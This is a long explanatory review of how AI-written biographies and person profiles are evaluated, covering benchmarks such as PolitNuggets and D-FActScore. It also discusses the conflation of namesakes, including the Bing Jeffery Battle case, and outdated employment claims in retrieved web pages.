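Zhu and colleagues audited the checker in three ways. Two Chinese-speaking assistants reviewed 500 claims about 50 of the Chinese officials and agreed with the automatic verdict on 91%. For 572 claims in the records of 18 OECD politicians, two assistants searched the web without knowing the model's verdicts and agreed with 88.2% of those verdicts on average. Results from Exa, a separate search service, matched 90.2%.

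These rates support the broad result. Checking errors alone are unlikely to explain a 17-point gain in recall, particularly since the same record was used for both the agent and Wikipedia. The precision figure of 0.90 is less certain. True precision would be below 0.80 if the checker was too lenient in all of the roughly 12% of cases where people disagreed with it, and close to 1 if it was too strict in all of them. The agreement rates do not show which kind of error was more common. The audits also covered only claims in the pool, so they could not reveal facts that no system had found.

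### PolitNuggets

Many of the facts in those biographies are easy to find. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026), a benchmark by the researcher who led the study above, tests whether agents can find the harder ones. It covers the careers of 400 politicians, 200 of them members of the US Congress and 200 cabinet members from other countries, and scores only facts that are absent from the politician's Wikipedia article. An agent either starts with the article and looks for what is missing, or starts without it and rebuilds the whole career.

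The benchmark scores each claim at two levels. At the event level, a claim about a post must have the right role, organisation and years. At the attribute level, it must also have the exact title and the right start and end months, to within one month. When an agent reports a fact that the reference record lacks, GPT-5-mini checks it against the evidence the agent saved and adds it to the record if the evidence supports it. This largely avoids penalising a system for finding facts that the record lacked.

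The table gives results for agents that started with the Wikipedia article:

| System and sample | Event precision | Event recall | Attribute precision | Attribute recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast, US | 89% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Grok-4-Fast, other countries | 87% | 62% | 57% | 40% |
| Gemini Deep Research, US | 91% | 68% | 59% | 44% |
| Gemini Deep Research, other countries | 89% | 58% | 57% | 43% |
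| Qwen-3-80B, other countries | 75% | 28% | 43% | 14% |

The agents' errors were mostly omitted events, and they made up comparatively few. Grok did nearly as well without the Wikipedia article as with it, though it needed more searches. Recall was lower outside the United States, where more of the evidence was in languages other than English. These models date from 2025, so the exact scores are out of date.

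About nine in ten of Grok's claims were correct at the event level, meaning they named a real post in the right years. Only about six in ten were correct at the attribute level, which also required the right months and exact title. This drop matters more to readers who rely on the details.

The checker's instructions probably raised the scores, because they include the line "if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, choose 'likely_true'". In a worked example about the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim, the evaluation marked 32 of 33 entries as fully supported. One of the 32 listed a sibling's name as "NA", and another listed him as a student at a university right after an entry for his degree from there. Empty and repeated entries like these raise precision without adding information.

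Zhu also had people rescore the biographies of 40 politicians, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.87. As with FActScore, totals can agree closely even when scorers disagree about single claims. A more direct check, using Exa, found that 82 of 2,243 facts the model had accepted (3.7%) were false, which suggests that the checker's leniency did limited harm for politicians. The two studies share a lead author, a checking model and most of their design, so neither independently confirms the other.

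### From politicians to private individuals

*PolitNuggets* tests systems on obscure facts about well-documented people, whereas a profile of a private individual needs ordinary facts about someone few pages mention. Zhu limited the benchmark to public officials partly because others could use the same techniques to profile private people.

Much of the agents' success depends on public office. Zhu and colleagues start each search with details that include a known office, which often identifies one person almost by itself, since a country has only one ambassador to Washington at a time. A job at Northside Clinic is much less useful for determining which Anna Berg a page describes, and the job may have ended.

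Holding public office also creates records. Of the roughly 22 pages the Grok agent kept per politician, about six came from governments and six from news organisations. When the researchers blocked Wikipedia, the agent kept about eight government pages out of 25. It could work without Wikipedia because official sources contained many of the same facts. A physiotherapist may have an entry in a professional register and little else from an official source. Governments also announce when ministers take and leave office, but few clinics announce a physiotherapist's departure.

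The method of measurement transfers worst of all. Suppose ten systems each write a profile of Berg from the same four pages. All ten may repeat the Northside job and the fraud conviction, and both claims enter the reference record if the checker accepts them. A careful system that left them out would then lose recall. Conversely, *PeopleSearchBench* acknowledges that checks that rely on web pages may underrate people with little online presence, because no page confirms what is true of them.

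Some instructions that do little harm to politicians would also seriously harm private people. The *PolitNuggets* prompt tells agents to leave no gaps in a career and to enter unemployed years as "Unemployed". A minister's career has few undocumented years, but most of Berg's career may have left no trace online. A system that followed this instruction could describe her as unemployed during years when she was treating patients.

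The coding result applies better to private individuals, because it concerns how well a model reads a text it already has. However, the Chinese articles were orderly accounts of one person's career, while a page that mentions Berg may be a club newsletter full of other names. The advantage of excerpts over full documents will probably shrink when there are only a few short pages to read.

The best evidence that high precision is possible for less prominent people comes from Chen and colleagues' volunteers, who checked their own profiles and confirmed a share of facts close to the figure for politicians. A typical profile of about 68 facts still contained five or six false ones. Half the people in the team's tests were scholars, who leave more traces online than most people, and an average over 30 people is weak evidence about those who share a name with someone else. A precision of 0.90 is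 therefore plausible for a private individual with a distinctive name and up-to-date employer information, but probably optimistic for Anna Berg.

At a precision of 0.90, a profile with 20 claims contains two false ones on average. If errors are independent, about 12% of such profiles have no false claims, 27% have one, 29% have two, and 32% have three or more. Clustering makes profiles with no errors and profiles with many errors more common. In a politician's biography, the two false claims may be minor posts in a long career, and journalists, opponents and staff are likely to notice them. In Berg's biography, they could be the conviction and the accident, and she may be the only person who knows they are wrong.

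Losing five points of precision to gain 17 points of recall is usually a good exchange for a political scientist studying hundreds of ministers, but it looks much worse for the subject of a single profile. If a profile contains 20 claims and errors are independent, a fall in precision from 0.955 to 0.90 cuts the chance of an error-free profile from about 40% to 12%.

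## Deciding which facts belong to the same person

Many of the false claims in a profile are true of somebody else. Conflation combines facts about two or more people into one profile. Every claim can then be true of one of those people, even though the whole profile doesn't fit any of them.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley generated by Llama-2-13b-chat, a language model from 2023. According to the biography, Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was a different man, from American football. A reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

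Some researchers call these composites "Frankenpeople", according to Business Standard's 2023 article *AI deception*. The article adds that a lack of online information about a person can cause them. A search for the person's name then returns mostly pages about namesakes.

### Scoring claims by person

FActScore, which judges each claim separately, gives the Hanley biography 100%, because every claim has support in one of the two Wikipedia articles. Citations do not reveal the problem either, because each sentence can cite a page that fully supports it even when the pages describe different people.

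Chiang and Lee built a test to measure how often models combine facts about different people who share a name. They drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to 4.6 people on average. For each name, software fetched the five 100-word Wikipedia passages that best matched a request for a biography. A model then wrote a biography from those passages alone, with a warning that some might be irrelevant. The passages kept their article titles, some of which included a label such as "swimmer", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

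The five passages covered, on average, about 2.2 people with the requested name. A model could reasonably write about one of them or about several separately, but it often combined facts about different people as if they were one person. One biography of John Hemming combined an explorer's birth and childhood with a second man's grammar school and a third man's physics degree from Oxford.

D-FActScore, the measure that Chiang and Lee propose, starts by splitting the text into claims, as FActScore does. The evaluator then works in three steps:

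1. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
2. For each group, find the real person who fits it best.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's article only.

The score is the share of all claims that pass. The Hemming biography reads as an account of one man, so all its claims fall into one group, and its score drops from 100% to 71%. A text that clearly separates two people does not lose points. One output that described a Mormon leader named Joseph F. Smith and then a congressman of the same name scored 87% on both measures.

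Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the text drew on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT's biographies usually made clear that there were several people. Llama's almost always seemed to describe one person, although they contained facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore because it copied sentences closely from the passages, so a source supported most of them. Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart, and it beat Llama on D-FActScore.

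When a model wrote about only one of several possible people, it picked the one with the most-read Wikipedia article in 45 to 55% of cases, about the same as choosing at random between two candidates. A request that contains only a name therefore leaves the choice of subject largely to chance.

Chiang and Lee also automated the scoring, using one model to group the claims and another to check them. The automatic version ranked the three models in the same order but gave Llama 86.4%, eight points more than the annotators did. It detected only about half of the drop that the annotators found.

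With the automatic version, run on all 500 names, a Llama model five times as large scored less than two points higher than the smaller model. Showing the models a worked example with an ambiguous name did not reliably help.

All the models in this test are now old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with current ones. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested whether five models could match people across historical sources on the Mongol world. Five of its test pairs were different people with identical names. Every model got all five wrong when given only the names. When the models were also given the source passages, they got every decision right except one, in which a model abstained.

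The sample is only five pairs, but the result suggests that newer models can separate namesakes when the text contains details that distinguish them. In a typical pair, the two people had incompatible dates, relatives and political settings.

On Anna Berg's draft profile, D-FActScore catches one more error than a checker that accepts any page with her name on it. It puts all ten claims in one group, because the draft reads as an account of one woman, and the physiotherapist fits that group best. The court report is not about her, so the conviction fails and the score falls from nine to eight out of ten. The Northside job still passes because the old staff page is about her, so the score remains above the true figure of seven.

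The calculation assumes that someone has sorted the pages by person. Wikipedia's editors do this by giving each person a separate article, but nobody has done it for the pages about the two Anna Bergs. Chiang and Lee discuss the similar case of a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia article. A checker would have to match the student's LinkedIn page with the right list of publications, perhaps by using a link from one to the other. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that this may be difficult when the pages contain too little information.

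D-FActScore also checks each group of claims against the person it fits best, who may not be the subject. If a draft profile of the physiotherapist grouped six true claims about the fraudster with four about the physiotherapist, the group would be checked against the fraudster and score 60%, although its factual precision as a profile of the physiotherapist is 40%. A profile containing only true claims about the fraudster would score 100%. An evaluator of profiles should therefore identify the subject first and check every group against that person.

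### How much detail a claim needs

Most checkers judge claims one at a time, so each claim has to make clear whom it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) examines how much detail this takes. In one example, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the checker receives only "Ann Jansson was a medallist", a page about an athlete of the same name appears to confirm it. Adding "a Swedish footballer" to the claim exposes the error.

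A claim can also include too much detail. Gunjal and Durrett consider a version that includes Jansson's date of birth and her club, Hammarby IF. Few pages about her mention her date of birth, so a strict checker would reject even true claims written this way.

A molecular fact is a claim that meets two requirements, decontextuality and minimality. Decontextuality means that the claim, read alone, identifies the person and event as clearly as it did in the original text. Minimality means that, of the versions that do this, the claim is the one that the most documents would fully support. For a claim about Jason Martin, "rugby player" is better than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys" because more pages will mention it.

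Suppose a biography includes the correct claim that Anna Berg qualified in 2009, and a professional register lists her name, profession and year of qualification. "Anna Berg qualified in 2009" could refer to anyone with that name. "Anna Berg, a physiotherapist, qualified in 2009" is more specific, and the register supports it. If the claim also includes her birth year and her former job at Northside, the register no longer supports all of it, and a strict checker will reject the claim even though it is true.

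To estimate how often extra detail causes such mistakes, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and had a model add context to them. When the context added a second fact, they generated an article that supported the original claim but left out that fact. For instance, a claim that an album came out in 2018 became a claim that a compilation album came out in 2018, and the article did not mention that the album was a compilation.

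The added detail turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 13.4% of all cases with a loosely worded instruction, and in 3.9% with the stricter instruction that the checker SAFE uses. Some of the additions were necessary, such as specifying that a tax deadline applied in the United States. The researchers judged the additions excessive in 9.6% and 1.7% of all cases, respectively. A biography can contain dozens of claims, so even these rates could produce some false rejections in each biography.

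They then tested 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's annotated biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and relied on the right person's page. The table shows the share of correct verdicts:

| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short claim alone | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Context under a loose instruction | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
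| Context under SAFE's instruction | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

All three ways of adding context helped. Molecular facts were the best at exposing unsupported claims, but the loose instruction did slightly better overall. The main argument for molecular facts is that they add less unnecessary detail, and the evidence is a sample of only 25 claims. Gunjal and Durrett judged 52% of the molecular versions minimal, compared with 16% under the loose instruction and 24% under SAFE's instruction, which usually left the name ambiguous.

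The results are weakest in the last column, where the checker missed about three in five unsupported claims even with molecular facts. These are the errors that matter most when a profile may contain someone else's criminal conviction.

The method also has a weakness with private individuals. It asks GPT-4 Turbo, from memory, whether several people share the name, and adds an identifying detail only if the answer is yes. This can work for Charles Osgood, a name several known people share. But the model's training text probably contained almost nothing about either Anna Berg, so the model may treat the name as unambiguous. For private individuals, it is safer to assume that every name is shared.

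### What a matching name is worth

Suppose 50 people are called Anna Berg, and a page bearing the name is equally likely to be about any of them. The chance that it is about the physiotherapist is 2%. If the page also names her town, and two of the 50 live there, the chance rises only to 50%. A match on name and town still looks convincing to someone who has never heard of the other Anna Berg there.

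A third detail, such as age, can separate the two women, though not perfectly. Newspapers get ages wrong, and two people may be about the same age. Suppose that a page about the physiotherapist gives an age that fits her 95% of the time, allowing a year either way. If the ages of adults are spread evenly over 60 years, a namesake's age will fall within the same three-year range about 5% of the time. When the age fits, the chance that the page is about the physiotherapist is:

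chance = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × number of namesakes still possible)

With one namesake left, this is 95%. With 49, it is only 28%.

| What the page gives | Chance that it is about the physiotherapist |
|---|---|
| Name only | 2% |
| Name and a fitting age | 28% |
| Name and town | 50% |
| Name, town and a fitting age | 95% |
| Name, town and an age that does not fit | 5% |

If a profile uses four pages, each with a 95% chance of being about the right woman, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are about her is only about 81%.

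The assumption that each person is equally likely can also be badly wrong, because some people appear on more pages than others. If the fraud trial produced nine local pages for every one about the physiotherapist, a page that matches on name and town has a 10% chance of being about the physiotherapist, and a fitting age raises that to only 68%. A system that counts people instead of pages will be too confident that a page is about the less visible person.

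An extra detail doesn't always add information. If a page gives the town, a telephone area code adds almost nothing, since two people in the same town probably share one. A system that counts the area code as an independent match will be too confident that two records describe the same person.

An error in an identifying detail can do far more damage than an ordinary false claim because it can produce many other false claims. Suppose the request for the physiotherapist's profile contains the fraudster's birth year, copied from a people-search site. Because the fraudster's pages now fit the request better, the same arithmetic gives the court report a 95% chance of being about the subject and the physiotherapist's real pages only 5%. The system will tend to keep the fraudster's pages and discard the physiotherapist's.

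The system can also introduce this kind of error during its own search. For example, it might start with only a name and a town, and the first page it finds might give an age. There is a 50% chance that the page is about the physiotherapist, but the system records the age as hers. It then finds the court report, which gives the same age, and puts the chance that the report is about her at 95%.

The true chance is still 50%, because the matching ages show that the two pages probably describe the same woman, but not which one. More pages with the same age would make the profile more consistent but no more likely to be about the physiotherapist. To settle the question, the system needs a detail already known about the physiotherapist that the other woman does not share, such as her profession.

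### Merging and splitting

A system that sorts pages by person can wrongly merge two people by putting their pages into one group, or wrongly split one person by putting her pages into separate groups. A split is likely when someone moves, changes jobs or takes a new surname. A rule that tolerates differences in address, job or surname causes fewer splits but more merges than a strict rule.

Researchers who sort publications by author, or web pages by person, commonly measure both errors by looking at pairs of pages:

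pairwise precision = pairs correctly grouped together ÷ all pairs grouped together

pairwise recall = pairs correctly grouped together ÷ all pairs that belong together

Merging different people's pages lowers pairwise precision, and splitting one person's pages into separate groups lowers pairwise recall. Pairwise precision and recall measure how well a system groups pages by person, so they differ from the factual precision and recall of a finished profile.

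Another common measure, B-cubed, scores each page separately. A page's precision is the share of pages in its group, counting the page itself, that are about the same person. Its recall is the share of that person's pages that are in the group. Evaluators average both scores over all pages.

Suppose a search finds four pages, three about the physiotherapist and one about the fraudster. One system merges all four. Another keeps the fraudster's page separate but splits the physiotherapist's pages into a group of two and a group of one.

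| Result | Pairwise precision | Pairwise recall | Pairwise F1 | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | B-cubed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four merged | 50% | 100% | 67% | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Physiotherapist split | 100% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 80% |

Merging scores clearly higher than splitting on pairwise F1 but slightly lower on B-cubed F1. Neither score reflects what the pages contain. Merging adds a fraud conviction to the physiotherapist's profile, while splitting leaves out the facts on one page.

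Pairwise scores also depend heavily on people with many pages. Someone with 100 pages contributes 4,950 pairs, while someone with two contributes one. A system can therefore score very well overall and still sort private individuals' pages badly. Evaluators can detect this by reporting results separately for people with few pages.

In a published profile, merging is usually the worse error, because a reader can see that a profile is short but can't tell that it describes two people. The error may harm both people, and others too. The physiotherapist appears to be a criminal, and someone checking on the fraudster may read that she is a qualified health professional.

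Splitting can do serious harm too when the missing page changes the meaning of the others. In the law review article *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas judge, calls one kind of false AI output "libel by omission". His hypothetical example is an article about the manslaughter case against the actor Alec Baldwin that doesn't mention that the case was dismissed. A system could make the same mistake by assigning a report of an arrest to one person and the report of the acquittal to another. A split can also hide a real conviction from a family hiring a carer.

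These exceptions do not justify merging on weak evidence. A system can group reports of the same court case by matching the charge, court and date, without deciding which Anna Berg was the defendant. It should keep the case out of both profiles until it can identify the defendant.

### Christos Panagopoulos and Jeffery Battle

Zhu and colleagues report that their agent distinguished between two people with similar names. It profiled Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek diplomat born in 1954 who was ambassador to the United States from 2012 to 2016. A simple search for his name prominently returns a physicist called Christos Panagopoulos and several other professionals, and the diplomat had no Wikipedia article for the agent to start from.

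The agent ran 20 rounds of searches and got 245 results. It used the personal and career details of the biography's subject to tell the men apart, and kept 25 pages about him, some in Greek. None of them was about the physicist, and the finished biography had a precision of 1.00.

This was easier than profiling Berg for several reasons. The diplomat's public office narrowed the search, and his career had little in common with that of his namesake, a physicist. The agent had instructions to confirm that everything it found was about him, and official records and event pages gave it several details it could compare with one another. Zhu and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it shows that an agent can separate namesakes, but not how often it does.

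In 2023, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, combined facts about two men with similar names. Jeffery Battle is a businessman, US Air Force veteran and adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University who calls himself the Aerospace Professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle went to prison after trying to join the Taliban. A search for "Jeffery Battle" produced a summary that correctly described the professor's company, military service, teaching post and degrees, then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison".

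Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition" because the facts are accurate for one man or the other but become false when the text joins them. The summary can be split into 11 claims, seven about the professor and four about the prisoner. A checker that accepted pages about either man as evidence would give it 100%, while D-FActScore would give it 64%.

The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search himself and got the same text, which he discusses in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* on The Volokh Conspiracy. He knew of no other website that connected the two men, so Bing had probably not copied the mistake. Ordinary search results would have listed pages about each man separately and left readers to tell them apart. Bing's text instead used the word "However" to present the conviction as a surprising turn in one man's life, so readers could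 not tell that it described two men.

The prisoner's name is spelled differently from the professor's and includes a middle name, but these differences are weak evidence that they are two people. Newspapers often misspell names and leave out middle names, so a system that ignores such differences will less often treat one person as two, but it will also merge the professor with the prisoner. Occupation would have been better evidence, since nothing in the professor's career matched the prisoner's record.

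According to Battle's complaint, he reported the error to Microsoft several times. The company removed the false result more than once, but it came back under other web addresses or alongside the autobiography he was promoting. Microsoft probably removed particular results without changing how its software matched names to people, so the software could make the same mistake again from the same pages.

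Battle sued on July 7, 2023, without a lawyer, and asked for $25 million. Microsoft responded that he had to take the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It relied on the terms of a Microsoft account he had opened in 2003, which covered disputes about Bing and its chatbot, Copilot.

On October 23, 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland agreed with Microsoft in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, ordering arbitration and putting the lawsuit on hold without deciding whether the summary was libellous. The judge found that Battle had accepted the terms when he opened the account and had agreed to later updates, including one he clicked through in October 2023, three months after he sued.

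*Defamation in the AI Age*, a later overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, still lists the case as on hold. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn whether Battle won anything.

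## Wrong affiliations and facts that are out of date

A profile can get a person's job wrong even if all its sources are about that person. Anna Berg left Northside Clinic in 2023, but D-FActScore counts the outdated claim that she works there as correct, so her draft profile scores eight out of ten.

An affiliation claim links a person to an organisation. It is a record with five parts: the person, the role, the organisation, the start and the end. Suppose Berg's correct record is Anna Berg, physiotherapist, Northside Clinic, 2016 to 2023. The draft gets most of this right and leaves out the end. Any of the other parts can go wrong too:

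| Part | The facts | The profile's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A namesake works at a bank | Berg works at the bank |
| Role | Berg taught at a university for one term as a visitor | She is on the university's staff |
| Role | Berg spoke at an association's conference | She is a member of the association |
| Organisation | A foundation paid for Berg's research | She works for the foundation |
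| Start | Berg joined in 2016, but the oldest page naming her is from 2018 | She joined in 2018 |
| End | Berg left in 2023 | She works there now |

Many of these errors arise because the software has no place to record how a person is connected to an organization. *JobHop v2* (2026), a collection of careers that a model extracted from CVs, has a field that distinguishes employment, freelance work, internships, volunteering and student jobs. A system that writes profiles from web pages needs more options, because those pages also mention people as speakers, members and grant holders.

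Simple rules can catch impossible records. *STEP* (2026), a study of career recommendation, cleaned the JobHop v2 data by swapping start and end dates that were slightly out of order, removing jobs that lasted more than 40 years, and merging exact duplicates. Berg's Northside record would pass such rules, because a job can have a start date and no end date.

### Three dates

Systems confuse three dates: when a fact held, when a site published the page, and when the software read it. Suppose Northside published its staff page in 2021 and a system reads it in December 2026. The page is good evidence that Berg worked there in 2021 but weak evidence that she still does. But its text is in the present tense, and if the page is undated, the only date the system has is the day it read the page. Old social media profiles have the same problem. If Berg entered her employer in 2019 and never logged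 in again, the site still shows it as her current job.

Many pages have no date that software can find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, looked for dates on pages that Google and three AI search services returned for questions about electronics and cars. They found dates on 43% to 93% of the pages, depending on the service and the topic. Publishers of product reviews have a reason to date them, so the share of pages with dates may well be lower for clinics' staff pages.

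The date on a page can also mislead. Sites update pages without changing the publication date, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a chosen date on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date. A new date can also make old information look current. For example, a clinic that redesigns its website may put a new date on every staff page without checking who still works there.

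Even the reading date can be wrong, because some AI search services answer from stored copies of pages. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed test pages and then asked about them again. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old version for a day or more. Such a delay adds little to an error about a job that ended three years ago, but it matters more after a correction. If Northside deletes Berg's entry, someone who looks her up the next morning may still read that she works there.

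### How long a job claim stays true

If a fixed share of people change jobs each year, the chance that an old employment claim is still right is:

chance = (1 − yearly share who change jobs)ʸᵉᵃʳˢ

If 15% of claims go out of date each year, a three-year-old claim is still right about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). After a little over four years, it is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Age of the claim | 5% change jobs each year | 15% | 25% |
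|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| 3 years | 86% | 61% | 42% |
| 5 years | 77% | 44% | 24% |
| 10 years | 60% | 20% | 6% |

A reasonable guess is that 15% of mid-career workers have changed employers in the past year. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one-third of wage and salary workers had 10 or more years* (2022), 19.2% of workers aged 35 to 44 had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 12.9% of those aged 45 to 54 and 78.5% of those aged 16 to 19. Some of these workers had come from outside the workforce, so the share who had changed jobs was lower. Tenure also differs by sector. The bureau's *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025) gives a median of 6.5 years for the federal government.

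The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. If every worker had a 15% chance of leaving each year, only about 20% would have been with their employer for ten years or more. The actual share was about a third, because some people move often and others stay for decades. A claim about someone who had already worked at a clinic for ten years when the page appeared is therefore probably safer than the table suggests, and a claim about a new recruit less safe.

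A page from 2021 can't mention a departure in 2023, so a missing end date is only weak evidence that the person still holds the job. A search of later pages might reveal the departure, but only if someone recorded it online. Suppose 614 of 1,000 three-year-old job claims are still right. If one departure in ten is recorded online, a search will find 39 of the 386 wrong claims, and 64% of the remaining 961 will be right. If nine in ten are recorded, the share rises to 94%. The recording rate is probably near the higher figure for ministers and near the lower one for physiotherapists.

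If 15% of current job claims go out of date each year, a publisher would have to recheck a claim within four months to keep it at least 95% likely to be right, or within about eight months for 90%. A recheck only helps if it finds newer evidence, which rereading the same staff page doesn't provide. Completed degrees and past jobs with known end dates don't need regular rechecks, so a publisher can concentrate on current employers, addresses and other facts that change.

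An "as of" date tells the reader how old the evidence is only if it is the date of the evidence. If the evidence is from 2021, "Berg works at Northside Clinic (as of December 2026)" is worse than giving no date, because it makes an old claim look recently checked. "Northside's website listed Berg as a physiotherapist in 2021" will stay true. If the page has no date and no other source supplies one, a system can describe the page as undated or leave the job out.

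For Berg, a checker that tests whether each claim is true now would look for a source newer than the old staff page. If it finds a current staff list without her name and a register entry giving a different employer, it rejects the claim that she works at Northside. The profile's score then falls from eight out of ten to seven, which is the correct figure. If the draft had said that she worked at Northside in 2021, the claim would have been correct and the profile's precision would have been 80%.

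### Checking current jobs against live pages

*PeopleSearchBench* tests whether four search platforms find people who match a request at the time of the search. Its 119 requests cover recruiting, sales, expert search and online influencers. A model splits each request into criteria, 2.7 on average. For example, a request for senior machine-learning engineers at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area has three: the role, current employment at Google, and the location. For each person a platform returns, another model call searches the live web and scores each criterion 1 if the person meets it, 0.5 if they partly meet it, and 0 otherwise. The person's grade is the average of these scores.

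| Platform | Overall score | Relevance precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessie | 65.2 | 70.2 | 8.2% |
| Exa | 55.0 | 53.8 | 18.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 54.3 | 16.8% |
| Juicebox | 45.8 | 44.7 | 24.6% |

Relevance precision measures how well the top ten people fit the request, not how factually precise their profiles are. The overall score averages relevance precision with scores for how many suitable people a platform finds and how usable their profiles are.

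The team behind Lessie, a subscription product, wrote the benchmark with researchers at McGill University and the University of Manitoba, and Lessie ranked first. The team published its code, and the checking model was not shown which platform had returned each person. But the team also chose the requests and the scoring. One of the three scores rewards profiles that explain why a person matches, which the team acknowledges may favour systems with built-in checks. Lessie's lead on relevance precision does not depend on that score, but an independent group would need to repeat the test before a buyer relied on the ranking.

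The benchmark is also a weak test of whether jobs are current. An engineer who has left Google but meets the other two criteria scores 0.67, and the benchmark counts anyone who scores 0.5 or more as qualified. The paper describes no check of page dates, so an old staff page could satisfy the criterion of current employment. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 86.5% of a sample of criteria, but they used the same search tools and could have been misled by the same old pages. The paper dates its tests to January 2025, yet it names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came out later. It is therefore unclear when the jobs were supposed to be current.

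### When old and new pages conflict

Even if the web has evidence that a job has ended, a system has to look for it, read it and use it instead of the older page. Systems have failed at each of these steps in recent experiments.

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested whether models look up current information. They collected 751 cases in which a public figure had left an official post between February and June 2026, and asked eight models about a sample of them, both directly and indirectly. For example, one direct question was whether Anne Hidalgo was currently mayor of Paris, a post she left in March, and one indirect question was which leaders of European capitals should sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. The researchers used an indirect question only if the model, without web access, had recommended the departed official in all three attempts.

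With their providers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, the models typically did 15 percentage points worse on the indirect questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, fell from 99.5% to 85.5%. When the researchers gave all the models the same search tool and read the logs, they found that in about half of the failures in a typical setup, the model never searched directly for whether the person still held the post.

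A request for a profile of Berg is indirect in the same way, because the user doesn't ask whether she still works at Northside. A system can turn every claim about the present into a direct question and search for the answer. The search will find news of a successor for a former mayor, but it may find nothing about Berg, and the system would then have to rely on the age of its evidence.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) examined what happens after the search. They assembled 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, including athletes' clubs and company officers. In August, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

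The team then gave Luna and six open-weight setups the same ten search results for each fact. When models relied on excerpts in the results, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. For athletes' clubs, the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time when they relied on excerpts and 2.1% of the time when they opened and cited a page. Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so these figures alone do not prove that reading the page prevents outdated answers.

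A smaller test, of 50 athletes who had changed clubs, is more convincing. When gemma-4-31b had to pick from search results, it confirmed the old club 14 times, each time without opening a page. When it was given the athlete's Wikipedia page, it made no such mistakes. A much smaller model, qwen3-8b, still made eight with the page.

In the test closest to checking a profile, the models received a short fact sheet with one outdated line. Luna missed the line 5% of the time, and the other setups missed it between 2% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 33% (qwen3-8b) of the time. All the changes were publicly recorded, in places such as Wikipedia or company filings, so the miss rates would probably be higher for private individuals.

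A model that reads both pages may still choose the older one. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave models one passage containing the current answer and two irrelevant passages. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added one outdated passage, its accuracy fell to 81%, and harmful (wrong or misleading) answers rose from 4% to 15%. The prompt included the current date and the date each document was last changed, so the model had the information it needed to choose correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but the test is close to Berg's situation, in which an old page and a new page conflict and the model has no memory of her to rely on.

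In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) help explain why dates are not enough. They tested models on 50 rules and recommendations, in fields such as medicine and law, that had later changed. For each one, they showed the model the same old document twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a date after the change. With dates alone, the models seldom switched to the new answer. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

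This favours giving the writing model records with an explicit end date, such as "Northside Clinic, ended 2023", rather than a set of dated pages, provided that someone, or an earlier step in the software, has established the end date. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) goes further by removing a fact from the material once a newer one has replaced it. That suits a post that only one person can hold. A new job doesn't necessarily mean the old one has ended, because a physiotherapist, for example, can work at two clinics at once.

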